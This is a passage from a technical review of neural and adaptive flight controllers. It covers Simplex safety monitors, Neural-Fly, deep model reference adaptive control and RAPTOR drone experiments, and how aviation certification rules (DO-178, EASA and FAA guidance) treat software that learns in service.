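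The penalty was essential in experiments by Phan and colleagues, who used two learning algorithms to train networks to balance a simulated pendulum. When the backup replaced each unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement, all 1,000 test runs of the resulting networks ended in an unrecoverable command. When the network instead received a penalty for its own command, none of the 1,000 runs did. Any controller that learns behind a safety filter may never learn which of its own commands are dangerous if it trains only on the corrected ones.

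The team then tested a simulated rover driving between 12 obstacles. The monitor switched to the backup if the rover could no longer stop at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. In 10,000 runs the monitor intervened in 456, and these gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues measured the effect by running the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points:

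| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Retraining helped more than continuing the original training with three million extra samples, probably because it concentrated on situations the rover encountered. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement might be smaller somewhere new.

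In the second test, a network controlled the insulin supply of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The backup could only turn the pump off, since no controller can take back insulin it has already delivered. The team deliberately undertrained the network, and the monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600.

These results show that a network can learn in service while a monitor limits the consequences. The safety proof does not depend on the retraining, which only makes interventions less frequent. But the retraining uses the same model as the monitor, so if damage made the model wrong, the network would also learn from false predictions.

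### Tests on physical machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex controllers for a real pendulum and a real rover. They ran the neural network and the safety software on the same chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should then leave the backup unaffected.

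For the pendulum, they estimated the recoverable set as an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1

where x holds the pendulum's angles and speeds, and P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The monitor switched to the backup when this value reached 1 and returned control when it fell below 0.1. After somebody pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose its balance, and the backup recovered it.

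The monitor checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was already conservative, and they never saw this cause a failure. The omission is reasonable for an experiment, but without the prediction the induction no longer holds, as the wall example shows.

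The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and exchanging data with the network and running it took up to 3.98 milliseconds. If the network missed a deadline, the monitor could detect the missing output and use the backup.

The rover used three safety zones in front and to the sides. The first two limited its speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the third stopped it. When the team threw a cardboard box into its path, the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover, and it still completed the course.

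The team also made the rover's side zones smaller, because cautious ones would have stopped it repeatedly and needlessly in a corridor only about two metres wide. They considered the smaller zones safe at the network's normal maximum of 1 m/s, although they had tested the front zones at about 3 m/s. That reasoning relies on a speed limit built into the unverified network, and Simplex is supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

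### Wrong models and shared sensors

The vehicle approaching the wall is safe only if it can brake at least as hard as the monitor's rule assumes. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. If it starts braking 10.49 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, even though the monitor followed its rule. To allow for such a road, the monitor would have to switch to the backup at 14 metres, and it would then interrupt the controller unnecessarily whenever the road was dry.

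Engineers can build such allowances into the model by considering every disturbance up to a fixed size. The guarantee then holds only for disturbances up to that size. As with the limits on adaptation described earlier, someone has to decide in advance how bad conditions might become.

A sensor error can cause the monitor and the advanced controller to fail together. If the distance sensor reads one metre too far, the monitor will allow full acceleration when the wall is actually 10.5 metres away, and the vehicle will hit it at 3 m/s. Nesti and colleagues' rover had this weakness because its network and monitor relied on the same laser scanner. The network also had a camera but used it only to recognise the end of the course. If the scanner missed a glass door, the network and the monitor would both treat the way ahead as clear.

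Auto GCAS checks that incoming data are plausible and tests its hardware and software in other ways. Without these checks, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But when a check finds a fault, the system switches its protection off, so a pilot with a failed sensor may also lose the backup. On the X-15, a single arcing motor disturbed both the instruments and the adaptive controller. A monitor on the same electrical supply might have failed too.

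Handing over control can cause a disturbance. A controller that keeps a running total of past errors may start with the wrong total and cause a sudden movement when it takes over. Sha and colleagues address this by running the new controller with its output disconnected, alongside the old one, until the new controller's commands settle. This works for a planned upgrade, but a backup for emergencies has to be ready at all times.

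### Damage that makes the backup unfit

The one-state aircraft from the stability proof shows what damage can do to a fixed backup. With a = 1, a backup with a gain of 3 is stable. If damage raises a to 6, the same backup gives

dx/dt = (6 − 3)·x = 3x

and any error grows about twentyfold each second. The recoverable set has shrunk to a single point, but a monitor that still uses the old model will hand control to the backup as if nothing had changed.

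NASA's canard tests on the F-15 suggest that switching to a trusted backup could itself be a serious danger. The destabilised aircraft had a much smaller gain margin with the neural network off. The conventional control laws were the backup, so disconnecting a network that was working correctly would have left the pilot with a much less stable aircraft. NASA created this failure in software and could in principle remove it, but real damage would remain after the switch.

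*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) presents a version of Simplex designed for this problem. Its monitor subtracts the model's predicted motion from the measured motion, then filters out rapid changes to estimate how far the aircraft has departed from the model. If this estimate grows too large, the monitor switches to a robust backup, even if the aircraft is still well inside the safe region.

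In a simplified simulation of an aircraft's pitching motion, a failure tripled the disturbances and modelling errors. The detector caught the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of 5,000 runs with different starting conditions. In the one-state example, the error would grow by about 80 per cent in that time, so the safe region has to be smaller than the true limits by enough to absorb such errors.

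Wang and colleagues offer two robust backups. One subtracts the filtered estimate from an ordinary feedback command. Its filter and gains are fixed, so it is linear and engineers can analyse it with established methods. The other is an L1 adaptive controller. Both provably keep the aircraft close to an ideal model after the damage, provided the designer knows the maximum possible size of the change. As that maximum grows, the region in which the backup can guarantee safety shrinks and may disappear.

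The proofs also assume that no sensor or actuator fails. In the model, damage adds an unknown term to the aircraft's motion but leaves the effect of its controls unchanged. Losing half the tail, or jamming one side of it as NASA did on the F-15, reduces that effect, so the guarantee does not cover it. To handle this kind of damage, the backup would need either enough margin to tolerate the change without learning or some ability to adapt. Engineers would have to verify an adaptive backup in full, because it would belong to the trusted part of the system.

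## How much of a neural controller needs to learn in flight?

A neural controller can cope with strong wind by adjusting as few as 12 numbers in flight, if engineers have trained the rest of the network beforehand. This makes verification easier because engineers can test the fixed part with ordinary methods before take-off. Other designs retrain the inner layers in flight, or freeze every weight and rely on the network's short-term memory. Most of the evidence comes from quadrotors, small drones with four propellers.

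### Neural-Fly

The force of the wind on a drone depends on both the wind and the drone's own motion. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, separate the two:

f ≈ φ(x)·a

Here f is the unknown force, φ(x) is the output of a deep network that receives the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. The team trained φ before flight and froze it. In flight, the controller estimates a and subtracts the predicted force from its command. This is the linear-weights case from the stability proof, with a trained network in place of hand-picked functions.

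Training took little data. A 2.6 kg drone flew random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s, and a desktop computer trained the network in five minutes. Because the drone leans further into a stronger wind, the network could have identified each wind from the lean and memorised its force, which would not carry over to new winds. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to identify the wind from the features φ, and penalised the first network whenever the second succeeded.

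The coefficients change 50 times a second according to

da/dt = −λ·a − P·φᵀ·R⁻¹·(φ·a − y) + P·φᵀ·s

The first term is leakage. The second compares the predicted force with y, the force the computer infers from the drone's measured acceleration. This term can correct a coefficient even while tracking is good, as long as the matching feature is active. The third term uses s, a combination of position and velocity errors. The stability proof depends on this term. R reflects how noisy the force measurement is.

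P is the adaptation gain, and the controller updates it too:

dP/dt = −2λ·P + Q − P·φᵀ·R⁻¹·φ·P

If a feature is inactive, the last term vanishes and the feature's gain rises towards Q/(2λ). This higher gain lets the coefficient adapt quickly when the feature becomes active again, but the leakage keeps the gain from growing without limit.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

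C₁·|d| + C₂·|ε| + C₃·(λ·|a| + |da/dt|)

with each quantity at its largest value during the flight. Here d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, and a now means the ideal coefficients. The last term grows when the leakage is strong or the wind changes quickly. The result does not require persistent excitation, but it leaves the three constants unspecified, so it does not give an error in centimetres. It also assumes that the drone produces the commanded force at once. A real quadrotor has to tilt first, and the team measured another 15 to 30 milliseconds of computing and communication delay.

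The team tested the controller on a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide, with a lap time of 6.28 seconds. One rival, incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), estimates the missing force directly from measured acceleration. The table gives mean position errors in centimetres:

| Wind | Nonlinear controller with integral term | INDI | L1 adaptive control | Neural-Fly's law without learned features | Neural-Fly |
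|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s | 28.2 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

The controllers in the last two columns use the same adaptation law, so comparing them shows the effect of the frozen network. The learned features cut the error by 22 to 43 per cent. The advantage over INDI falls from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent in winds of 12.1 m/s, twice the strongest in the training data. Features trained on a different, 1.4 kg drone worked nearly as well, with errors 0.5 to 1.1 centimetres larger.

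### Retraining the inner layers during flight

Frozen features limit what the controller can represent. Consider a simplified controller with one feature, the square of the drone's speed. If a fault adds a constant push of 1 newton, the controller can cancel it at 1 m/s by raising its coefficient by 1. But if the drone then accelerates to 2 m/s, the same increase produces 4 newtons, and the controller overcorrects by 3 newtons until it adapts again. With a feature that didn't vary with speed, the controller wouldn't have to keep relearning.

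*Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2019) describes a method intended to supply such features. A standard adaptation law with projection updates the outer weights, while a slower process retrains the inner layers on batches of recent data. The controller then swaps in the new inner layers and keeps adapting the outer weights.

The retraining needs examples of the correct output, but in flight nobody knows the true disturbance. The method therefore uses the outer layer's estimates as training labels. Joshi and Chowdhary argue that these estimates approach the true disturbance as the tracking error goes to zero. However, they prove only that this error stays bounded, so the labels may remain somewhat wrong.

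The proof treats a swap as an extra disturbance. If ε₁ is the network's ordinary approximation error and ε₂ is the largest change in output that a swap can cause, then for a single state the Lyapunov function falls whenever

|e| > (ε₁ + ε₂)/aₘ

With aₘ = 2 and ε₁ = 0.1, a swap that changes the output by up to 0.4 raises this threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

This argument has a gap, because the proof uses the same ideal outer weights before and after the swap, though each set of features has its own. In an extreme case, retraining might reverse the order of two features, so that the ideal weights change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The Lyapunov function would then jump, which ε₂ does not account for. Projection still limits the weights, so the error should stay bounded if the features do, but the bound could be much looser than the published one.

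In *Asynchronous Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control*, Joshi, Virdi and Chowdhary (2020) used the method to fly a Parrot Mambo, a small commercial quadrotor. The drone adapted the outer weights 200 times a second. A separate computer retrained the inner layers and sent each update over Bluetooth as soon as it was ready. If the connection dropped, the drone kept using its last set of features.

The team damaged a rotor blade so that its tip would break off while the drone hovered a metre above the ground. With a conventional fixed-gain controller, the drone crashed in both flights. An adaptive controller with a shallow network kept control in four of eight flights, and the deep version did so in all eight. If the two adaptive controllers were equally good, all four failures would occur with the shallow one only about 4 per cent of the time. However, the blades broke at unpredictable moments,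 so the flights were not identical.

*Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023) describes batch updates of inner layers as "essentially performed offline" and contrasts them with newer Lyapunov-based laws that adapt every layer continuously. The slower batch approach has an advantage for verification because each new set of inner layers arrives complete, so a computer could test it on recorded data before the swap. Joshi and colleagues did not include such a check.

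### A frozen network with a memory

Engineers can also train a network on so many different vehicles that it needs no weight changes in flight. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and trained a separate controller for each. They then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 controllers. The whole process took about 36 hours on a laptop.

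The resulting network has 2,084 frozen weights and 16 hidden values that it carries from one step to the next. These values let it respond to how the drone has reacted to earlier commands. Although the network was not trained to estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, a linear formula based on the hidden values accounted for 95 per cent of the ratio's variation between vehicles in simulation.

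Eschmann and colleagues flew the same network on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure of eight lasting 5.5 seconds, the average error was 0.20 metres. On one drone, the network's error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a controller trained specifically for that drone. The network also kept control with a mixture of two- and three-blade propellers, and it recovered when a blow from below tilted a drone by more than 90 degrees.

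Another frozen controller estimates the vehicle's properties from its recent history of sensor readings and commands. According to *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), it could handle vehicles whose properties varied over a range up to 16 times as wide as the training range. It also adapted quickly to off-centre payloads, wind and weakened motors.

The evidence for RAPTOR is experimental, with no stability proof. Emami and colleagues note that neural controllers designed without a model of the plant have often lacked a solid mathematical basis for stability. In RAPTOR's tests, some drones bobbed up and down, and the team reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. In another simulation, a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12 stayed under control but had a substantial height error. The training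 set only included ratios up to 5, and when the team limited the quadrotor's thrust to that ratio, tracking became excellent.

### Does freezing the weights avoid the certification problem?

Mostly, it moves the problem from the weights to the internal state. The one-state adaptive controller from the stability proof follows two rules at each time step:

new k = k + g·e·x·Δt

u = −k·x + aₘ·r

An engineer could describe the controller as a small recurrent network, with the constants g and aₘ as its frozen weights and k as its hidden state. RAPTOR has the same structure, but it has 16 hidden values instead of one, and it uses a learned update rule where this controller uses a derived one.

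*Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) proves that a recurrent network with fixed weights can classify signals that depend on an unknown parameter, and notes that such networks can also solve adaptive control problems. A rule against changing weights in flight would therefore still allow adaptation.

A recurrent controller's behaviour still depends on its past inputs when its weights are frozen, so testers face the same continuous range of possible controllers as they do when the weights change.

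Freezing the weights keeps every copy of the software the same, so a test on one applies to all of them. RAPTOR's hidden values reset when the network takes control, which prevents changes from building up over months of service. But Neural-Fly could also reset its 12 coefficients before each flight. For verification, how long a controller retains what it has learned may matter more than whether engineers call the changing numbers weights or states.

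A hidden state is also harder to check than an explicit estimate. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises RAPTOR's training as complex and computationally intensive, and instead pairs a single learned policy with a physics-based estimator. RAPTOR can be trained on a laptop, so the criticism about computing is hard to defend. The case for an explicit estimator is stronger, because engineers can set limits on its output, as they can with indirect adaptation.

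### Larger updates and a larger aircraft

Other recent projects change far more than 12 numbers in flight. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a quadrotor system that retrains three networks every three seconds to correct its model of the drone's motion. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units, so the connections between those layers alone contain about 49,000 weights across the three networks.

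In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a drone's top speed on a back-and-forth course rose from a cautious 2.0 m/s to 7.3 m/s after about 100 seconds of learning. A workstation on the ground did the learning and sent commands to the drone 50 times a second. This is strong evidence that learning in flight can improve performance quickly, but an aircraft relying on such a system would need a dependable data link or a much more powerful onboard computer.

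Adapting a small part of a large network can also be enough. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) reports a test in which a quadrotor carried 35 per cent extra mass and only 100 parameters, about 1 per cent of the network's weights, were adapted. Position tracking improved by 21 per cent on a figure of eight and by 26 per cent on a circle. The drone used INDI, an existing method for correcting disturbances, both with and without adaptation, so these improvements were additional to any from INDI.

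*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant test on a full-size aircraft, flown on a Cessna Citation II business jet in 2022 and 2023. The controller used no pretrained network and started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. It fitted a small linear model to the measured motion, then used reinforcement learning to find commands that would keep future errors low.

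In ten trials, the controller learned first and then held its parameters fixed while it followed a series of pitch or roll commands. Five of these trials failed. In the other 11, it kept learning throughout, and all of them met the team's criteria. The difference may not be due to continuous learning alone, because the team flew the ten trials first and used them to work out suitable test signals and learning times. In two of the failures, the model had the wrong sign, an error that standard stability proofs rule out by assumption.

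The later trials included flights with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees. None included damage or a pilot giving commands, and the controller handled only one axis at a time. It also needed 20 to 25 seconds of test movements before it took control, which may be more time than a damaged aircraft has.

Some prominent flight tests of AI have a different purpose. The US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 under human supervision. The programme is building infrastructure for developing combat AI, so these flights provide little evidence about how a control law should adapt to damage.

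### Comparing the three designs

| Design | What changes in flight | What the theory establishes | Changes handled in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 12 coefficients | Error shrinks exponentially to a bounded region | Wind up to 12.1 m/s, including varying wind |
| Deep model reference adaptive control | 20 outer weights per control axis, plus occasional new inner layers | Bounded error, with a gap in the treatment of swaps | Broken rotor tips, and wind acting on a loose cloth under the drone |
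| RAPTOR | 16 hidden values and no weights | No stability guarantee | Different vehicles, added weight, mixed propellers, wind and blows |

Neural-Fly has the clearest guarantee, but that guarantee covers only a narrow kind of change. The controller adapts only its estimate of the force on the drone, while a conventional controller with fixed gains handles its attitude. A broken rotor also twists the drone, and Neural-Fly's coefficients would not correct for that directly. O'Connell and colleagues say their method could extend to attitude control, but they have not tested how the two levels of control would interact.

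RAPTOR has handled the widest variety of changes, most of which resemble something in its training. The mixed propellers are an exception, because every simulated drone it trained on had four identical ones. But nothing in its design forces the error down when a failure is unlike the training data. An explicit adaptation law keeps responding to the error even then, but this helps only if the features can represent the failure and the actuators still have enough force to correct it.

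Deep model reference adaptive control is the only one of the three designs with repeated flight tests in which a part breaks mid-flight. It also changes the most during flight, and its proof is weakest when it receives new inner layers.

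## Do certification rules allow software that learns in service?

No aviation rule forbids software that learns in service, but no aviation authority has said what evidence would be enough to approve it for flight control. The European and US aviation authorities have started their recent work on AI with models that stop learning before approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with medical devices, and can approve changes in advance if the manufacturer submits a plan that specifies the changes and how it will test them.

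### How the FAA approves software

The FAA accepts software developed under DO-178, a standard from RTCA, a private association of aviation organisations. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. Developers may propose another way to show that their software is safe, but Jacklin notes that nobody has defined one, so the industry generally treats the standard as a requirement.

The amount of work depends on what a failure could do. Engineers assess the worst case and assign the software a level:

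| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every condition, showing that it can change the outcome of its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement in the code |
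| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | None | Nothing |

Suppose the code switches on a neural network if a monitor detects a failure and either the pilot has pressed a button or an automatic mode is active. One test can execute every statement, and two can produce both outcomes. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests.

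Each test must come from a requirement. Developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes any code that no requirement covers. They then lock the configuration by giving the software and its settings a part number. Any later change requires another analysis of its effects and usually new tests.

The one-state adaptive controller would easily pass most of these checks. Its adaptation law, dk/dt = g·e·x, needs only one line of code with no decisions in it, so a single test covers it even at level A. The line traces to a requirement to reduce the tracking error, and it never changes. But engineers can infer almost nothing from full coverage about how the aircraft will behave, because that depends on the value of k. In the earlier example, k settled at 4.3 when the ideal was 3, and with the same code it would have settled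 at another value after a different manoeuvre.

Whether a new value of k counts as a change to the software is open to interpretation. An ordinary controller's accumulated error also changes many times a second, and nobody assigns a new part number each time. But the accumulated error only adds to the command, while k changes the loop's stability margins.

The question becomes harder to answer if the aircraft keeps its learned gains after landing. Under DO-178C, developers can manage a file of settings separately from the program, but they have to verify the file too. Stored gains would amount to a settings file that the aircraft rewrites on every flight.

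The standard has one precedent for approving changes in advance. An airline can alter "user-modifiable" software without going back to the regulator, as long as the changes stay within approved constraints and cannot interfere with the protected part of the program. This rule covers changes that people make one at a time. It works because the developer has shown that no permitted change can affect safety, which could not be shown for an adaptive flight controller because its changes affect safety by design.

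### Jacklin's gap analysis

In 2008 Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 tasks and asked which ones would be harder for adaptive software. He marked 19 as no harder, including tool qualification, configuration management and delivery of the source code. He put the safety assessment, which lists the ways the software can fail, in the same group, although he noted that adaptation makes it more complex. The six harder tasks were:

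- defining how well the software must perform
- defining the rest of its requirements
- writing the verification plan
- writing the test cases and procedures
- writing the certification plan that the developer agrees with the FAA
- collecting records of the software's development

The last two were harder partly because of the first four and partly because engineers had no established procedures for designing and testing adaptive systems.

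A common approach to testing is to choose several values for each uncertain parameter and simulate every combination, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Jacklin's example has three parameters with five values each, which takes 125 runs (he mistakenly gives 243). Testing five values for each of the 23 weights in the F-15's network would take about 10¹⁶ runs, or roughly 380,000 years at a thousand runs a second, even with airspeed and altitude fixed. The network would never reach most of those combinations, but testers would have to prove which ones they could leave out.

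Flight testing cannot supply the missing evidence either. Jacklin notes that certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion. If that means one failure per billion flight hours, showing it by flight testing with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours.

The difficult part of the verification plan is showing that the algorithm learns the right thing quickly enough. Jacklin suggests testing the algorithm separately on a contrived aircraft model with a single known solution. This test would catch coding errors and poorly chosen adaptation gains, but he acknowledges that it could not verify a network with many equally good sets of weights.

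He also thinks it "highly possible" that Lyapunov analysis will never provide the assurance that certification needs. Most engineers do not find Lyapunov proofs easy to follow, and a proof that only control theorists understand may not persuade the official who has to sign the approval.

Another gap comes from how control engineers work. Under DO-178B, developers should define their tests before writing code. In practice, an engineer usually simulates a promising design, adjusts it until it works and then documents the result. The failed attempts go unrecorded, although the standard calls for records of the development. Adaptive controllers make this worse because engineers often have to find suitable adaptation gains by trial and error.

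Jacklin suggests that developers could either narrow the controller's job until they can say exactly what to test, or fly it with monitors that continuously assess its performance. He adds that making adaptation a tool that the pilot switches on might allow certification in a less demanding category. His example is a button on a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft that levels the wings, even from a bank of 75 degrees. The FAA treated the button as part of the autopilot.

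A Cirrus pilot who ignores the button still has a normal aircraft to fly, which weakens the comparison. If a damaged airliner can stay in the air only with its adaptive controller on, a fault in that controller could be catastrophic regardless of who turned it on.

### Are the existing methods enough?

Some developers told the FAA and NASA that the methods they already use are enough for adaptive software to satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin cites a 2005 conference talk by Santhanam for this argument. The talk was about whether adaptive flight control software could meet level A.

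Jacklin agrees that all the documents can be written, but he objects that there is no measure or precedent for judging whether they are good enough.

The developers are right that nothing in the text of the rules excludes learning, and Jacklin is right that a complete set of documents can still leave the main question unanswered. But his argument is circular, since the first applicant needs a precedent that only a first approval can create. A regulator can set that precedent by first approving uses where a failure would do little harm.

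Jacklin also proposes adding a safety case, a document that identifies every hazard and explains how the developer controls it. Regulators already use safety cases for nuclear plants in Europe and offshore oil installations in Australia. A safety case argues that the developer followed every best practice, which Jacklin acknowledges may not be the same as proving that the system is safe. He adds that software that satisfies DO-178B could also be unsafe.

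### What the FAA and NASA studies recommended

In a 2016 study that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree with the developers. They conclude that adaptive systems need no major change to the regulatory framework, but they want much more work done before software development begins and more reliance on analysis than on testing.

They found adaptive systems too varied for a general answer, so they worked through an imaginary flight controller. It keeps fixed settings until the pilot, a health monitor or a failure triggers it, and then updates its parameters on board. The study sets five safety objectives for it:

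- The learning algorithm is stable and converges, as shown during development.
- Monitors check that this remains true in flight.
- The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off does not jolt the aircraft dangerously.
- It does not learn from noise or drift away from a good solution when there is nothing useful to learn.

NASA's F-15 project had tools for several of these, such as its dead zones and floating limiter, but it was weakest on the first.

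Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that developers write the safety case first, derive the system's requirements from it, and then apply DO-178C. They consider DO-178B inadequate. DO-178C came with supplements that let developers use mathematical models and formal proofs as evidence, which they consider essential because learned parameters can take too many values to test.

Two of the techniques this plan needed did not exist. One would divide the possible learned values into a small number of groups that behave alike, so that engineers could verify one group at a time. The other would measure how much of the learned range they had verified, as code coverage does for statements and decisions.

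In the one-state example, the first technique is easy. If projection keeps the gain between 2 and 5, the delay the loop can tolerate falls steadily from 0.60 seconds at the lowest gain to 0.28 seconds at the highest. An engineer who shows that the aircraft's delay is below 0.28 seconds has covered every fixed gain in the range, though not the effects of changing between them. With 23 interacting weights, the engineer can't rely on a steady trend like this to find the worst case.

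The existing framework can accommodate the evidence, but nobody yet knows how to produce all of it. The team also ran out of resources before it finished comparing its controller with DO-178C. For some of the standard's objectives, it could not determine whether adaptation caused special difficulty.

Some of the study's requirements are also hard to meet. It requires every learned parameter to stay within a range that guarantees stability, but acknowledges that engineers may be unable to set such limits for a direct controller. It also requires the error to shrink to almost zero, which the proofs that allow for noise cannot guarantee. It recommends L1 control for its proven stability and convergence, but does not discuss the dispute over what L1's adaptation contributes.

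The recommendations are much simpler for networks that stop learning before delivery. Developers should show that the training data are correct and complete, test the network on separate data, and check its behaviour between the test points. They should also show that they have disabled the means of updating the network, so it cannot start adapting by accident.

In a 2015 study for NASA, Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and identified the certification gaps for each.

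In 2018 Nguyen listed five gaps from Jacklin's 2008 paper: requirements, stability proofs, benchmark simulations, onboard monitors and a certification plan. Researchers had worked on all of them, but he did not consider any closed. He thought the lack of practical tools for analysing stability was perhaps one of the biggest barriers, because the available theory was often too conservative to use.

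The lack of benchmarks is a more ordinary problem and probably easier to fix. Developers can earn certification credit for high-fidelity simulation, but each team uses its own simulator. Regulators therefore cannot easily tell which simulations are good enough, or whether one adaptive controller is better than another. NASA proposed common measures in 2009, covering stability margin, transient response, steady-state error and limits on the controls. Nguyen said these still needed validation in simulation and flight.

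He advised designers to use as few adaptive parameters as possible, remove sources of randomness such as random starting weights, and rely on methods that regulators already accept. NASA had already moved toward simpler controllers on the F/A-18.

### The European position

The most detailed guidance on machine learning in aircraft comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which issued the second version of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper* in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). The paper describes what the agency is likely to expect from applicants, but it is not binding. It covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can also choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time.

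EASA's main new idea is learning assurance. Ordinary development assurance traces requirements to lines of code, which does not work for behaviour learned from data. Learning assurance covers the training data, the learning process and the trained model's performance on new data. EASA defines it as the work that shows developers have "identified and corrected" the errors in the learning process. That definition fits a process that has finished, but an aircraft that learns in flight can make new learning errors after the developers' work is done.

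The paper's stated scope covers offline learning, where the model is frozen at the time of approval, and excludes adaptive and online learning.

A neural flight controller would face another barrier even with frozen weights. Primary flight control software on an airliner is normally level A, and EASA says it will initially refuse applications that put supervised learning in software at level A or B. The agency cites its limited operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of its own objectives. It will accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D.

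EASA also rules out lowering the level of software within a machine-learning component. Engineers can often justify a lower level for one part of a system when an independent part protects against its failure. The restriction therefore seems to block the most obvious use of a Simplex design in certification, which is to develop the neural controller to a lower level because a trusted backup can take over. The industry standard F3269 takes the opposite approach for unmanned aircraft. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

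On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step from guidance towards rules with its proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow.

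Article 15, in that section of the AI Act, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The drafters probably had in mind systems such as a hiring tool that learns from its own past choices. In an adaptive flight controller, every output influences the next input, because the command moves the aircraft and the sensors measure the result. This feedback can be dangerous. In the F-15's network, for example, a higher gain caused oscillations that raised the gain further. Article 15 does not provide a test for distinguishing a harmful loop from a useful one.

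The proposal is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a draft third version of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present.

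The addition of reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in service. A developer can use the method on the ground and deliver a frozen network, as with RAPTOR, or use it in the air, as in the Cessna Citation flights. These two uses pose very different problems for a regulator.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) explains how it expects to deal with systems after approval. It calls for configuration control and continued monitoring, and suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. It also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. This advice suits a frozen model that may become out of date and that people decide when to replace. The paper does not discuss a model that replaces its own parameters.

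### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes training before it enters service and stays the same until its developer issues a new version. A learning system keeps changing while in use. The FAA treats this distinction as a guiding principle because the two need different kinds of assurance. It plans to proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses.

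The roadmap sets a direction for the agency's work but doesn't give applicants a way to show compliance. A company with an adaptive flight controller would still have to negotiate what evidence to provide, case by case.

A "learned" system can still adapt. RAPTOR would probably count as "learned" because its weights are frozen, but its hidden values adjust to each drone in flight.

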